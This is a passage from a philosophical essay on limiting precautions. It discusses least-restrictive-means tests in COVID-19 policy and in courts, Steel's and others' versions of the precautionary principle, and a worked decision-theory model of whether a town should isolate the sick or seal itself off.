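Restrictions on liberty are seldom equally effective, as with the education campaign and the quarantine that Allen and Selgelid compare. Savulescu points out that forbidding all contact with friends and family saves more lives than limiting it. If the goal is to prevent deaths, the necessity condition therefore can't rule out the ban, and officials could use the same reasoning to defend one further restriction after another.

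The rule's answer depends on the goal. If officials aim only to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, limiting contact might be enough, and they wouldn't need to forbid it. The rule doesn't help them choose the goal, and the goal is as arbitrary as the cut-offs that Lazar rejected.

The bioethicist Nancy Kass, quoted by Allen and Selgelid, has a more flexible version, in which officials should choose the less burdensome of two options as long as the benefits "are not significantly reduced". Officials can then choose a slightly less effective measure, but they still have to decide how much reduction is significant.

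Savulescu thinks the choice is about how to distribute benefits and burdens. In 2020, before there were vaccines, he and his colleagues modelled the British epidemic. According to the model, restricting only people over 50 would have saved more than 400,000 lives compared with an unmitigated epidemic and prevented the health system from collapsing. A general lockdown would have saved more people, but it would have restricted everyone under 50 as well.

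Savulescu asks whether this extra restriction is an easy rescue for the young. He cites estimates that about 0.004 percent of infected people in their early twenties died, compared with about 7 percent of those over 85. Older people would therefore gain much more from staying at home, while younger people would lose schooling and social life mainly for the benefit of others. Turkey confined people over 65 for an extended period so that younger people could go out. Savulescu thinks a selective restriction can be more proportionate than a general one, though he does not claim that Britain should have done the same as Turkey.

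The policy would work only if older people could be shielded while the virus spread among everyone else, and Savulescu concedes that this is an open question, since households mix and care workers have families. The philosopher Frances Kamm also objected on moral grounds that similar reasoning would let the state lock up potential murder victims instead of murderers if that were cheaper and prevented more murders. The analogy is imperfect, because a murderer is morally liable to be harmed and a young person who might carry a virus is not. But it shows that Savulescu's policy confines the people in danger and leaves free many of the people who might infect them. Savulescu answers that older people also endanger others, because they are the most likely to fill the hospitals. This is true in an emergency, but most people would not think that needing a hospital bed is much like attacking someone.

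### The dispute over COVID-19

Before COVID-19, many public health experts opposed long and widespread restrictions. In 2006 Donald Henderson, who had led the smallpox eradication campaign of the World Health Organization (WHO), and several colleagues argued that communities cope best with epidemics when normal social life is disrupted least. WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), a report on influenza, advised against contact tracing, quarantine of people exposed to the infection, entry and exit screening, and border closures, however severe the pandemic. Many governments took these measures in 2020 and imposed lockdowns as well, so critics accuse them of abandoning their own norms when those norms were most needed.

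Governments may have been right to go against this advice. Influenza passes from person to person too quickly to leave much time for tracing contacts, and the coronavirus of early 2020 was somewhat slower. But governments owed the public an explanation of why measures experts had judged too costly or ineffective were now worth using.

WHO (2026) suggests against using stay-at-home orders, or even stay-at-home recommendations, to reduce the spread of influenza. It says governments should consider them only in epidemics of high or extraordinary severity. This advice is conditional and rests on what WHO rates as low-certainty evidence, so it does not prove that the lockdowns of 2020 were unjustified.

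Schüklenk (2024), in *Public Health, Public Health Ethics Principlism, and Good Governance*, argues that governments made no effort to show that they were using the means that infringed liberty least. One of his examples is Ontario, which closed its provincial parks and nature reserves, making even a solitary bike ride on a deserted trail illegal. COVID-19 spread mainly in crowded indoor places. Closing the trails did little harm to families with large homes and gardens, but it took away a brief escape for people in overcrowded or abusive homes. The principle of the least restrictive means is easy to apply here, because leaving the trails open would have reduced protection very little. If officials feared crowds at the entrances, they could have limited the number of visitors.

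School closures are a harder case. Many countries effectively closed their schools for one to two years, mainly to stop children from infecting older and more vulnerable people. Schüklenk objects that no politician publicly weighed the lives saved against the healthy years that children would lose, or showed that closing schools was the best way to protect the vulnerable. Such a comparison would have been very uncertain. He cites Christakis and colleagues, who estimated that the schooling American children missed in 2020 could shorten their lives by a total of 13.8 million years based on American studies, or 0.8 million based on European ones. But even the lower figure is large enough that governments should have considered this harm.

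Schüklenk partly blames ethicists, who listed principles without explaining what to do when they conflicted. British Columbia's list had eight, including utility, distributive justice and the least coercive and restrictive means, and it left decision-makers to choose among them. He would prefer guidance derived from a single coherent ethical theory. His criticism applies less to the five conditions of Childress and colleagues, because a policy has to meet all of them. But one of those conditions, proportionality, still requires officials to weigh health against liberty and doesn't specify the weights. A single theory might specify them, but many citizens would reject the theory.

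His complaint about openness is more convincing. Governments often said that they were "following the science", but science cannot determine how much schooling a child should give up to protect a stranger. A policy defended this way fails the condition of public justification, even if it turns out to have been the right one.

Critics also have to allow for how little anyone knew at the beginning. In *Public justification and expert disagreement over non-pharmaceutical interventions for the COVID-19 pandemic*, Dahlquist and Kugelberg (2023) argue that states may act under uncertainty, though not without empirical support. They start from the common view that a coercive policy is legitimate only if the state can justify it to every citizen. People who hold this view usually think such a justification requires scientific consensus on the facts supporting the policy. Dahlquist and Kugelberg argue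 that most of the measures against COVID-19 lacked that consensus and so would count as illegitimate. They reject the requirement because a state that has to wait for consensus can't respond effectively to a pandemic.

This is a good defence of acting early in 2020. It is a weaker defence of keeping the same restrictions a year later, when governments had had time to collect evidence and try milder alternatives. It doesn't help Ontario either, because a state can have the authority to act on disputed evidence and still use it badly.

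### The least restrictive means in court

Courts in many countries apply a similar rule to laws and orders that restrict rights. Lawyers call the whole test "proportionality", although it includes necessity too. In the British version, as Savulescu describes it, (1) the objective must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must (2) be rationally connected to that objective, (3) go no further than necessary, which is the "least restrictive means" requirement, and (4) strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. The blockade of Chinatown would fail the second step, because ethnicity had no rational connection to the disease, and the third, because confining the Chinese residents was no more necessary than confining anyone else.

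The result of the third step depends on how the court describes the objective. Savulescu admits that if the objective is to reduce illness and death, restricting only older people is not strictly necessary, since a general restriction would also achieve it. His adapted test then requires restrictions to be no greater than necessary to limit exposure to the virus. A government could exploit this dependence on the objective by describing its own very narrowly, for example as keeping children out of classrooms, which would always make closing the schools necessary.

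The third step also requires a court to know what the alternatives would achieve, and with a new disease nobody may know. At the beginning of the pandemic, scientists could not say whether people without symptoms spread the virus. If only people with symptoms spread it, isolating the sick might have worked about as well as a general lockdown, making the lockdown unnecessary. Otherwise, isolating the sick would have missed many of the people spreading the virus.

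Courts could adopt a general rule about what to assume when the danger is uncertain. Assuming the less dangerous possibility protects liberty and assuming the more dangerous one protects health, but either assumption may settle the case before the court has compared any measures. The legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed instead that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. This rule counts doubt against drastic measures, but it could also prevent a government from acting early against a disease that might kill millions, because early action has to rely on poor evidence.

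During the pandemic, courts often deferred to governments on the facts. That is sensible when the government has better information, but a court that always defers can reject only measures that are plainly unreasonable. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more demanding in an earlier case about the criminal ban on cannabis possession. It examined the evidence parliament had relied on, updated it, and deferred only after confirming that the remaining uncertainty could not be resolved.

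Without resolving the uncertainty, a court can strike down a restriction if a milder one would work as well in every scenario the experts take seriously, as was probably the case with the restriction on empty trails in Ontario. It can also require the government to say which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, and to review the restriction at fixed intervals as evidence comes in. But a short restriction is not always mild, since a patient who dies during a week when the hospital bars visitors never sees her family again.

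## The least costly precaution in the precautionary principle

Under Alexy's rule, courts would demand better evidence for more drastic measures. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act despite poor evidence, because evidence about a new danger is often poor when a decision is most urgent. But if a suspicion can justify acting, something has to limit how drastic the action may be. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the Wingspread statement sets no limit. People can nearly always think of one more precaution that would make the harm a little less likely.

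Daniel Steel's version of the principle has a limit because it includes a preference for the less costly precaution. He arrived at this preference while answering a seemingly more damaging objection, that the principle forbids the precautions it requires.

### Too weak or too strong

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection: weak versions of the principle are trivial, and strong versions contradict themselves.

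Weak versions, such as Rio's, only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Hardly anyone disagrees, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn. Weak versions also demand very little. Turner and Hartzell observe that someone can comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as the reason.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) also calls the weak versions a truism, though he thinks they are useful against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

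Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He objects that this version would forbid every option, including doing nothing, whereas the usual complaint is that it would cost too much.

If a government bans nuclear power because of the risk of an accident, electricity companies will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The ban therefore creates a possible risk to health, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids the ban. Strict testing of new medicines similarly protects patients from unsafe drugs but delays good ones, and some patients may die waiting. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

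Some of Sunstein's cases involve measures that governments took or considered. When American officials proposed a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and lead their customers to dig private wells, where the water could be worse. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and it is unclear whether this was good for their health overall. Sunstein quotes Maurice Tubiana's view that someone should have compared the radiation damage avoided with the anxiety, depression and suicides that the move may have caused.

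Sunstein thinks people overlook such effects because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, so a drug's side effects worry them more than the lives it could have saved. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and many think of nature as benign.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that the paralysis arises only if every risk, however small, triggers the principle and acting is about as risky as not acting. Most versions cover only serious dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) describe moderate formulations, which are the most common in law. These treat the possibility of severe and irreversible damage as a reason to take precautions, though not regardless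 of their drawbacks. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar add that Sunstein has since accepted a role for the principle.

So the strong version doesn't accurately reflect what most defenders of precaution believe. But this reply doesn't help when both options carry serious risks, as nuclear power and coal may. A moderate version then gives a reason to ban nuclear power and a reason to keep it, but no way to compare the two reasons.

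Reserving the principle for the very worst dangers does not help either. The philosopher Neil Manson, whose argument Turner and Hartzell summarise, considered a *catastrophe principle*, which requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. Critics answer that God might instead punish people who believe out of fear, so believing could also lead to eternal suffering. Manson similarly objects that any remedy might cause a catastrophe of its own. A ban on a new fertiliser might lead to a famine, and the famine to a war. This is very unlikely but possible, so the catastrophe principle rules out the ban as well as the fertiliser.

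Steel finds several earlier attempts to escape this problem inadequate. For example, a minimum standard of evidence would exclude wild speculation about wars, but evidence that the remedy is harmful may also meet that standard.

Per Sandin suggested that each use of the precautionary principle has a context in which one danger stands out. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, that danger is infection, so in Sandin's view the spread of resistant bacteria doesn't count. Steel argues that it should count, because there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect.

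Other defenders relied on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government acts when it regulates, so on that view the harm a cordon does to healthy residents should weigh more heavily than the harm the authorities fail to prevent by leaving the town open.

### Steel's three parts

The most general part of Steel's principle is the *meta-precautionary principle*, under which officials may not use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about a serious environmental threat. It restricts the rules that officials may use to choose a precaution, excluding any rule that would prevent action because of scientific uncertainty. For example, officials could not insist on proof that a precaution's expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because they often lack the probabilities needed to calculate them. The meta-precautionary principle doesn't determine which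 precaution to take, such as whether to limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. This version of the principle is weak but not trivial, since it excludes a method that many regulators use.

The *tripod* is a rule with three blanks to fill in:

- the *harm condition*: how bad the possible outcome must be,
- the *knowledge condition*: how good the evidence must be that the activity could lead to it,
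- the *recommended precaution*: what to do if the other two conditions hold.

Steel calls each way of filling in the blanks a *version* of the principle. One of his examples requires a ban if an activity could cause irreversible harm. Another requires an alternative, if one is feasible, when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

The remaining part is *proportionality*, by which Steel roughly means that a precaution should be more aggressive when the threat is more plausible and more severe. He makes this precise with two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires officials to prefer the less costly of the precautions they can consistently recommend.

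Steel's efficiency compares precautions with each other, so it is a form of necessity. "Proportionality" in ethics usually means a comparison with doing nothing. Efficiency is very close to choosing the least drastic effective measure, provided that "costly" covers every kind of harm. If "costly" covered only money, sealing a town might be more "efficient" than paying for an isolation ward.

If officials considered only efficiency, they would choose the least costly precaution even if it were useless, so they also need a standard of effectiveness. In Steel's standard, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, officials first choose a safety target and define the harm condition as a failure to meet it. They then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that they can apply consistently.

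Suppose the council of the town with the unexplained deaths wants to keep further deaths below ten, so the harm condition is ten or more further deaths. For the knowledge condition, the council might require a known way for the deaths to happen. "Somebody can imagine it" would be too loose, because somebody can imagine ten deaths from almost anything, including a riot over the isolation of three patients. A new infection meets the stricter condition and such a riot does not, so the council can consistently isolate the patients.

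A cordon might fail the consistency test. If 30 residents depend on dialysis at a hospital outside the town, a cordon could kill ten people by a known mechanism, so the version of the principle that recommends sealing the town also recommends against it. The council could solve this by letting ambulances through. Both measures would then be consistent, and efficiency would favour isolation if it were enough to meet the target.

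The meta-principle also applies to efficiency. Steel says officials should not compare precautions in a way that makes uncertainty an excuse for continual delay. If nobody is sure whether isolation works as well as a cordon, the council should not spend months finding out while people die. This answers a worry about trans fats, where the search for a milder policy could have delayed a useful one.

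Steel also mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, then precaution cannot justify one. Consistency would be a problem because a knowledge condition loose enough to cover weapons Iraq might have had would also cover the deaths and disorder a war might cause.

### A carbon tax and a catastrophe

Steel's main illustration is climate change. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that fits this case. Its knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism, and its harm condition is a catastrophe. Suppose the recommended precaution is to restrict the activity substantially.

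Greenhouse gas emissions meet both conditions. The mechanism is plausible, and Steel considers it reasonable to call the possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. To check for consistency, one asks whether restricting emissions could also cause a catastrophe. According to Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. Steel finds little basis for predicting economic catastrophe from a loss of that size.

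This loss is a large sum of money but small compared with ordinary growth. If the world economy grew by 2.5 percent a year, a loss of 1 to 3.5 percent would delay the income expected for 2050 by five to seventeen months. That delay would not be a catastrophe for the world as a whole, so the version of the principle that recommends the tax doesn't also recommend against it. But some people could lose much more than the world average. If the tax made food and fuel unaffordable for the poorest billion people, it might well fail the test, and the government would have to compensate them or choose another policy.

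A ban on all fossil fuels starting next month would leave farmers without diesel for their tractors and many hospitals without power, and millions of people could die. This catastrophe also has a plausible mechanism, so the version of the principle that rules out emissions also rules out the ban. Officials should then compare only the remaining policies for efficiency. If a carbon tax and detailed regulations would cut emissions equally, they should choose whichever does less harm.

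Consistency works well in this example because the tax is far from catastrophic. It works less well when the remedy is terrible but the threat is worse. Suppose a catastrophe means at least a million deaths. A remedy that kills two million people fails the test even if it is the only way to save 100 million. Raising the threshold to ten million deaths fixes this, but then a remedy that kills nine million passes, even if the threat would kill only eleven million and may not be real. Efficiency would exclude that remedy only if a less harmful one were available. A precaution can therefore meet Steel's definition of proportionality without being proportionate in the usual sense, so officials still have to compare it with doing nothing.

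The result also depends on which costs count as harms. Kramer and colleagues proposed three constraints on the precautionary principle, including consistency, and counted opportunity costs (the benefits of spending the same resources differently) as harms. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) accepts the constraints but sees a "potentially devastating implication" in counting opportunity costs this way, because almost any expensive precaution might then count as catastrophic. Spending one percent of world output on clean water and medicine could probably save millions of lives. But it seems wrong to blame a carbon tax for the deaths this spending could have prevented unless the money would otherwise have been spent that way.

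Precautions can also have good side effects, such as cleaner air when power stations burn less coal. Steel objects that *risk trade-off analysis*, the study of the new risks that regulations create, counts only the bad side effects. Manson replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the method could count both, so the criticism applies only to the people who have used it so far. He seems right, and officials who want to know which precaution is least costly have to count both.

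### Other ways to limit the precaution

Other philosophers and economists have limited the precaution in different ways. David Resnik's principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is to take "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. Among other things, a reasonable measure is effective, cost-effective and proportional to the nature of the threat. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a close precedent, even if it is extremely unlikely.

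Resnik does not intend his criteria as a complete list, and none of them is strictly necessary. This makes his principle more flexible than Steel's. An official could choose a somewhat costlier precaution because the less costly one was much less effective. Steel's efficiency requirement allows this only if the less costly one misses the safety target. But two officials could both use Resnik's criteria and reach opposite conclusions about a cordon, because he doesn't say how much weight to give each criterion.

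According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall matches the remedy to the evidence and the threat. If there is evidence stronger than level E that an activity poses a threat more serious than level T, the remedy should be more potent than level R. A threat's seriousness depends on the size of the harm and its likelihood. Remedies range from averting the harm to repairing the damage or adapting to it.

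He also wants remedies to produce evidence about the threat and about what works against it. If a remedy is more likely to do so, weaker evidence and a smaller threat are enough to justify it. This somewhat strengthens the case for mild measures, because they can also be informative. If the council isolates the three patients and tests everyone they met, it may find out whether the illness spreads by contact. A cordon without testing protects the neighbouring towns but reveals much less about the illness.

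However, "more potent than R" is only a minimum, so the formula allows a government to use a remedy far more potent than it needs. Randall does hold that precautions should not increase the overall threat people face, and that officials must weigh his principle against other moral, political and economic considerations. His limits on drastic remedies come mostly from those other considerations, whereas Steel includes the preference for less costly precautions in the principle itself.

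Lauren Hartzell-Nichols thinks it is a mistake to look for a single precautionary principle, and she proposes separate principles for particular kinds of threat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her principle for catastrophic harm has eight conditions covering what counts as a catastrophe, how much officials must know, and which precautions are appropriate. Before acting, officials should identify all the available precautions, estimate how effective each is, and name the people responsible for carrying them out.

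Steel doubts that this position is stable, because if the separate principles have something substantial in common, there is a single principle after all, and if they don't, calling them all precautionary means nothing. This objection matters for interpreting treaties that refer to "the" precautionary principle, but less for officials who face one particular threat. A narrow principle helps them by making clear when it applies. It also requires them to list the alternatives, which is useful because they need more than one option to choose the least drastic effective measure.

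### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission adopted a communication on the precautionary principle in February 2000. As Sunstein summarises it, officials should first make a scientific evaluation of the possible harm and may use the principle when the data are inconclusive or imprecise. Their measures should then meet several conditions:

- They are proportional to the chosen level of protection.
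- They do not discriminate.
- They are consistent with similar measures already taken.
- They rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including an economic analysis where this is appropriate and feasible.

"Consistent" here means treating similar risks alike, so a measure could meet the Commission's condition and still fail Steel's. The Commission's condition on proportionality is closer to what Steel calls efficiency. Suppose regulators set a limit for pesticide residue on apples. If washing the apples is enough to meet the limit, banning the pesticide goes further than the chosen level of protection requires. But if the limit is zero, a ban may be the only way to meet it. The Commission notes that risk "can rarely be reduced to zero", which gives regulators a reason to avoid such limits, but they may still choose one.

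Regulators also have to examine costs and benefits, which should exclude the most wasteful limits. But the Commission says that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can damage people's health. If he is right about the second point, giving health absolute priority doesn't make sense, because an expensive precaution can protect health in one way and harm it in another. It is more reasonable to give health extra weight.

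Adopting the principle has not made Europe cautious about everything. Sunstein cites research by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found that Europe had been more precautionary than the United States about hormones in beef but less so about mad cow disease.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and how much caution is enough

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson complains that Steel never explains what makes an outcome catastrophic. Steel's examples are severe warming, which almost everyone would call a catastrophe, and the carbon tax, which almost nobody would. They don't show where the line is, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. If an effective tax cost 15 percent of world output, it would be hard to say whether Steel's version of the principle could consistently recommend it. Manson makes a similar complaint about "irreversible",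 which Steel seems to use for damage that takes a long time to repair, though he doesn't specify how long.

Steel could reply that his safety targets let officials make the harm condition as precise as they like. They could, for example, draw the line for the town at ten deaths. But a precise line is no less arbitrary. A cordon expected to cause nine deaths would pass and one expected to cause ten would fail, and Lazar rejected this kind of sharp cut-off in cases of self-defence.

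Turner and Hartzell have a different worry. They ask how anyone could identify the most cost-effective precautions, which one version of the principle requires. People can avoid a risky activity, make the harm less likely or less severe, or prepare to repair it afterwards. Choosing between these options requires some knowledge of how the activity causes the harm, but when the knowledge condition is weak, the principle applies before anyone has that knowledge.

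This problem is serious for precise comparisons, but less so when one precaution is clearly milder and would work in every scenario experts consider plausible. The costs of a precaution may also be easier to estimate than the danger. For example, economists can estimate the cost of a carbon tax without knowing exactly how much damage warming would do. But if the milder precaution would work in only some scenarios, then under Steel's meta-principle officials should not wait for certainty, and they can't use efficiency to decide which precaution to choose.

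Manson also thinks Steel's approach counts the same harms two or three times. Steel's principle applies to scientific research as well as to regulation. Manson uses genetically modified crops to show how caution might accumulate. Scientists who use precautionary standards are more likely to classify a crop as potentially harmful. Their government, following the meta-principle, tells its regulators to use some version of the precautionary principle, much as President Reagan in 1981 required a cost-benefit analysis of new federal regulations. The regulators then choose a version designed for such crops and apply it to the scientists' report, which was already cautious.

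In toxicology, for example, scientists usually estimate an acceptable dose for people by dividing the acceptable dose in animal experiments by 100, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose animals tolerate 100 milligrams of a chemical, so the scientists recommend a limit of 1 milligram. A regulator who doesn't know that this includes a safety margin might add a tenfold margin and set the limit at 0.1 milligrams. People may then consume only a thousandth of the dose that animals tolerated, although nobody decided that the margin should be so large. The stricter limit could even do harm, since Sunstein warns that combining several margins of safety may push people towards more dangerous products.

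Steel could answer at least part of this objection. An instruction to use some precautionary rule doesn't count any harm again, so harms are counted twice at most. Scientists can also prevent this double counting by reporting their best estimate separately from the safety margin. Consistency also requires officials to be equally cautious about the alternatives. If they count speculative harms from a genetically modified crop, they should also count speculative harms from the pesticides that farmers would use without it. Even so, a regulator who ignores the margins already in a scientific report may choose a more drastic measure than the threat justifies.

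A deeper problem, Munthe (2015) argues in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, is that consistency and efficiency don't show which version of the principle to use, though they limit the precautions that each version can justify. Munthe disagrees with Steel that consistency eliminates versions that ban everything. He thinks such a version would never justify a precaution, just as a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns never applies. There are also countless ways to set the harm and knowledge conditions so that the resulting precautions are consistent and efficient, and some would require people to give up far more for safety than others. Munthe calls this sacrifice the "price of precaution" and thinks only an ethical theory of risk could determine how high it should be.

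Steel's procedure partly answers the question, because it specifies how to choose the knowledge condition once officials have a safety target. But they still have to choose the target. Sunstein estimates that lowering the arsenic limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would save between five and 112 lives a year, at a cost of more than $200 million. This is roughly $1.8 million to $40 million per life. Officials could satisfy efficiency by meeting either limit in the least costly way, but they would still have to decide whether the additional lives saved were worth the additional cost.

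## How likely and how bad a threat must be to justify a drastic measure

Whether a harsher but more reliable measure is justified depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do. The example of the town with the unexplained deaths, now with invented numbers, shows where the answer changes. A single unit of harm covers deaths, lost freedom and lost income, and includes any extra weight for harm to bystanders.

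### Numbers for the town

Let p be the probability that the deaths came from a deadly infection. An infection that nobody stops would cost L = 1,000 units. Isolating the sick costs 2 units and has a 0.8 chance of stopping the infection. Sealing the town costs 20 units and has a 0.95 chance. If a measure fails, the town suffers the whole loss and the cost of the measure as well. The expected loss from each option is therefore

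cost + p × (1 − effectiveness) × L.

| Option | Expected loss | At p = 1 percent | At p = 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000p | 10 | 200 |
| Isolate the sick | 2 + 200p | 4 | 42 |
| Seal the town | 20 + 50p | 20.5 | 30 |

Isolation is better than doing nothing when 2 + 200p is less than 1,000p, which happens when p is above 0.25 percent. Sealing is better than isolation when 20 + 50p is less than 2 + 200p, which happens when p is above 12 percent. So if p is between 0.25 and 12 percent, the council should isolate the sick and leave the town open.

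Sealing the town is better than doing nothing when p is above 2.1 percent. Between 2.1 and 12 percent, sealing is proportionate but unnecessary, so a council that asked only whether it would do more good than harm would seal the town too early.

Even at a 12 percent chance of infection, if the council sealed the town in 100 such cases, about 88 would be false alarms. Sealing would cost 1,800 units more in total than isolating, but the extra protection in the other 12 cases would be worth the same amount on average. A false alarm alone therefore does not show that the council made a bad decision.

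The 12 percent threshold follows Lazar's comparison of extra harm with extra protection. It is the extra harm of sealing (18 units) divided by the extra protection if the infection is real (0.15 × 1,000 = 150 units). The threshold is sensitive to both. If confining healthy people were bad enough to raise the harm of sealing to 40 units, the threshold would rise to about 25 percent. If sealing did 20 units of harm but were only 5 percentage points more effective than isolation, the threshold would be 36 percent.

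### When the possible loss is much larger

If the infection would cause a loss of 100,000 units instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes, both thresholds fall by a factor of 100. Isolation is then better than doing nothing when p is above 0.0025 percent, and sealing is better than isolation when p is above 0.12 percent.

At p = 1 percent, the expected loss is now 202 units with isolation and 70 with sealing, so the council should seal the town. When the possible loss was smaller, the same probability meant it should isolate the sick. The doctors have no new evidence of an infection, and the cordon is no milder or more reliable than before. This is the main objection to choosing the least drastic effective measure, because the rule does little to restrain a council that has a slightly more effective option when the possible loss is so large.

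In this model, sealing the town is better than isolation whenever p × L is more than 120, so a disaster ten times as bad justifies sealing at a tenth of the probability. At the 0.12 percent threshold, the council would seal the town over about 830 false alarms for every real infection. If the possible loss were a billion units, the threshold would be about one in eight million, and no doctor could tell whether the probability was above or below that.

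A defender of the milder measure can ask how anyone knows that sealing works better. With L = 100,000 and p = 1 percent, sealing is worth the extra cost only if it is at least 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed. Comparing past outbreaks might reveal a difference of 15 points, but probably not one of 2. But this objection weakens as the possible loss grows. At L = 10 million, an advantage of about 0.02 points is enough, and the council could easily expect sealing to be at least that much better even if nobody could measure the difference.

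The costs may also grow with the threat. If a more dangerous infection required the government to seal 100 towns instead of one, and isolation also cost 100 times as much, the threshold would return to 12 percent. But if an infection is more dangerous because it kills more of the people who catch it, the government might not need to seal more towns to contain it.

### When the measure could cause a disaster

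So far the model has assumed that sealing can do at most 20 units of harm. A cordon could do much more if it backfired. Suppose there is a probability b that the cordon sets off fighting between the town and its neighbours, and that the fighting would be as bad as the infection. (The calculation adds the two losses if both disasters happen.) The expected loss from sealing is now

20 + 0.05 × p × L + b × L.

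Sealing is better than isolation only if (0.15 × p − b) × L is more than 18. The 0.15 is how much more effective sealing is than isolation, so 0.15 × p is the probability that sealing prevents a disaster that isolation would not have prevented. Unless this is greater than b, the probability that sealing causes a disaster, sealing cannot be the better choice, however large L is.

At p = 1 percent, b therefore has to be below 0.15 percent for sealing to be better than isolation. If L is 100,000 and b is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 170 units with sealing and 202 with isolation. If b is 0.2 percent, the expected loss with sealing rises to 270, so isolation is better. Raising L to a million with b still at 0.2 percent widens isolation's advantage, because the expected loss is then about 2,500 units with sealing and 2,000 with isolation.

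This is a good answer to the claim that a large enough threat justifies any measure. A larger threat also makes a possible backfire matter more, if the backfire would be as bad as the threat. The condition resembles Steel's consistency rule, but it compares two probabilities, so it permits a remedy that might cause a catastrophe if the remedy is more likely to prevent one.

This answer does not always hold. If the fighting could do at most 1,000 units of harm, it would matter less as L grew, and a threat of 100,000 units might still justify the cordon. Sealing one town is unlikely to kill as many people as a pandemic could. The milder measure may also backfire, for example if nurses on the isolation ward carry the infection home. In that case, b should be the difference between the two measures' probabilities of backfiring.

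Both probabilities may also be very hard to estimate, and the council should require the same kind of evidence for both. If the available evidence cannot show which is greater, the size of the possible disaster does not help the council decide.

### Choosing without probabilities

If the doctors have never seen deaths like these before, the council may have no value for p that it would defend. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and philosophers have used two of them to make the precautionary principle precise.

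Under *maximin*, people choose the option with the best worst outcome, so they need only rank the outcomes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. People using maximin would choose the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. This seems too cautious if the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, since it gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would be absurd if the outcome of 5 had only a 1 percent chance.

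Under *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best outcome available in the same circumstances. Calculating regret requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

Suppose L is 1,000 again, and the council knows how reliable each measure is but not whether there is an infection. The table gives the expected loss in each case.

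| Option | Infection | No infection | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 930 |
| Isolate the sick | 202 | 2 | 132 |
| Seal the town | 70 | 20 | 20 |

(The 202 and 70 also appeared above, because a certain loss of 1,000 has the same expected value as a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000.)

If there is an infection, sealing the town is the best option, and isolating the sick instead would lose the council 132 more units. If there is no infection, doing nothing is best, and sealing the town would lose 20 more units. Minimax regret therefore favours sealing.

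In this model, minimax regret favours sealing over isolation whenever L is above about 253, however unlikely the infection is. When the council used probabilities, with L at 1,000, it needed p to be above 12 percent to justify sealing. So a council that ignored probabilities could seal the town after every cluster of deaths that an infection might explain.

The council reaches the same answer if it applies maximin to the table, where the worst figures are 1,000 for doing nothing, 202 for isolation and 70 for sealing. But the figures for isolation and sealing are averages over success and failure. If the council instead compares the worst final outcomes, it faces a loss of 1,000 units from doing nothing, 1,002 from failed isolation and 1,020 from failed sealing. Under maximin it should then do nothing, because a failed measure adds its own loss to that of the disaster.

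The result would be the same if isolation caused a loss of only a thousandth of a unit and almost always worked. Maximin over final outcomes counts against any precaution that causes some loss and might fail to avert the worst outcome. Maximin may therefore forbid almost every precaution, even though it seemed extremely cautious.

Minimax regret can also give a different answer when applied to final outcomes. If isolation might succeed where sealing would fail, the greatest regrets are 998 units for doing nothing, 982 for isolation and 1,018 for sealing, so isolation is best. But if sealing works whenever isolation does, the greatest regret for sealing falls to 20, and sealing is best. The council would have to decide which case applied, although it might know very little about the infection.

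### The dying lake

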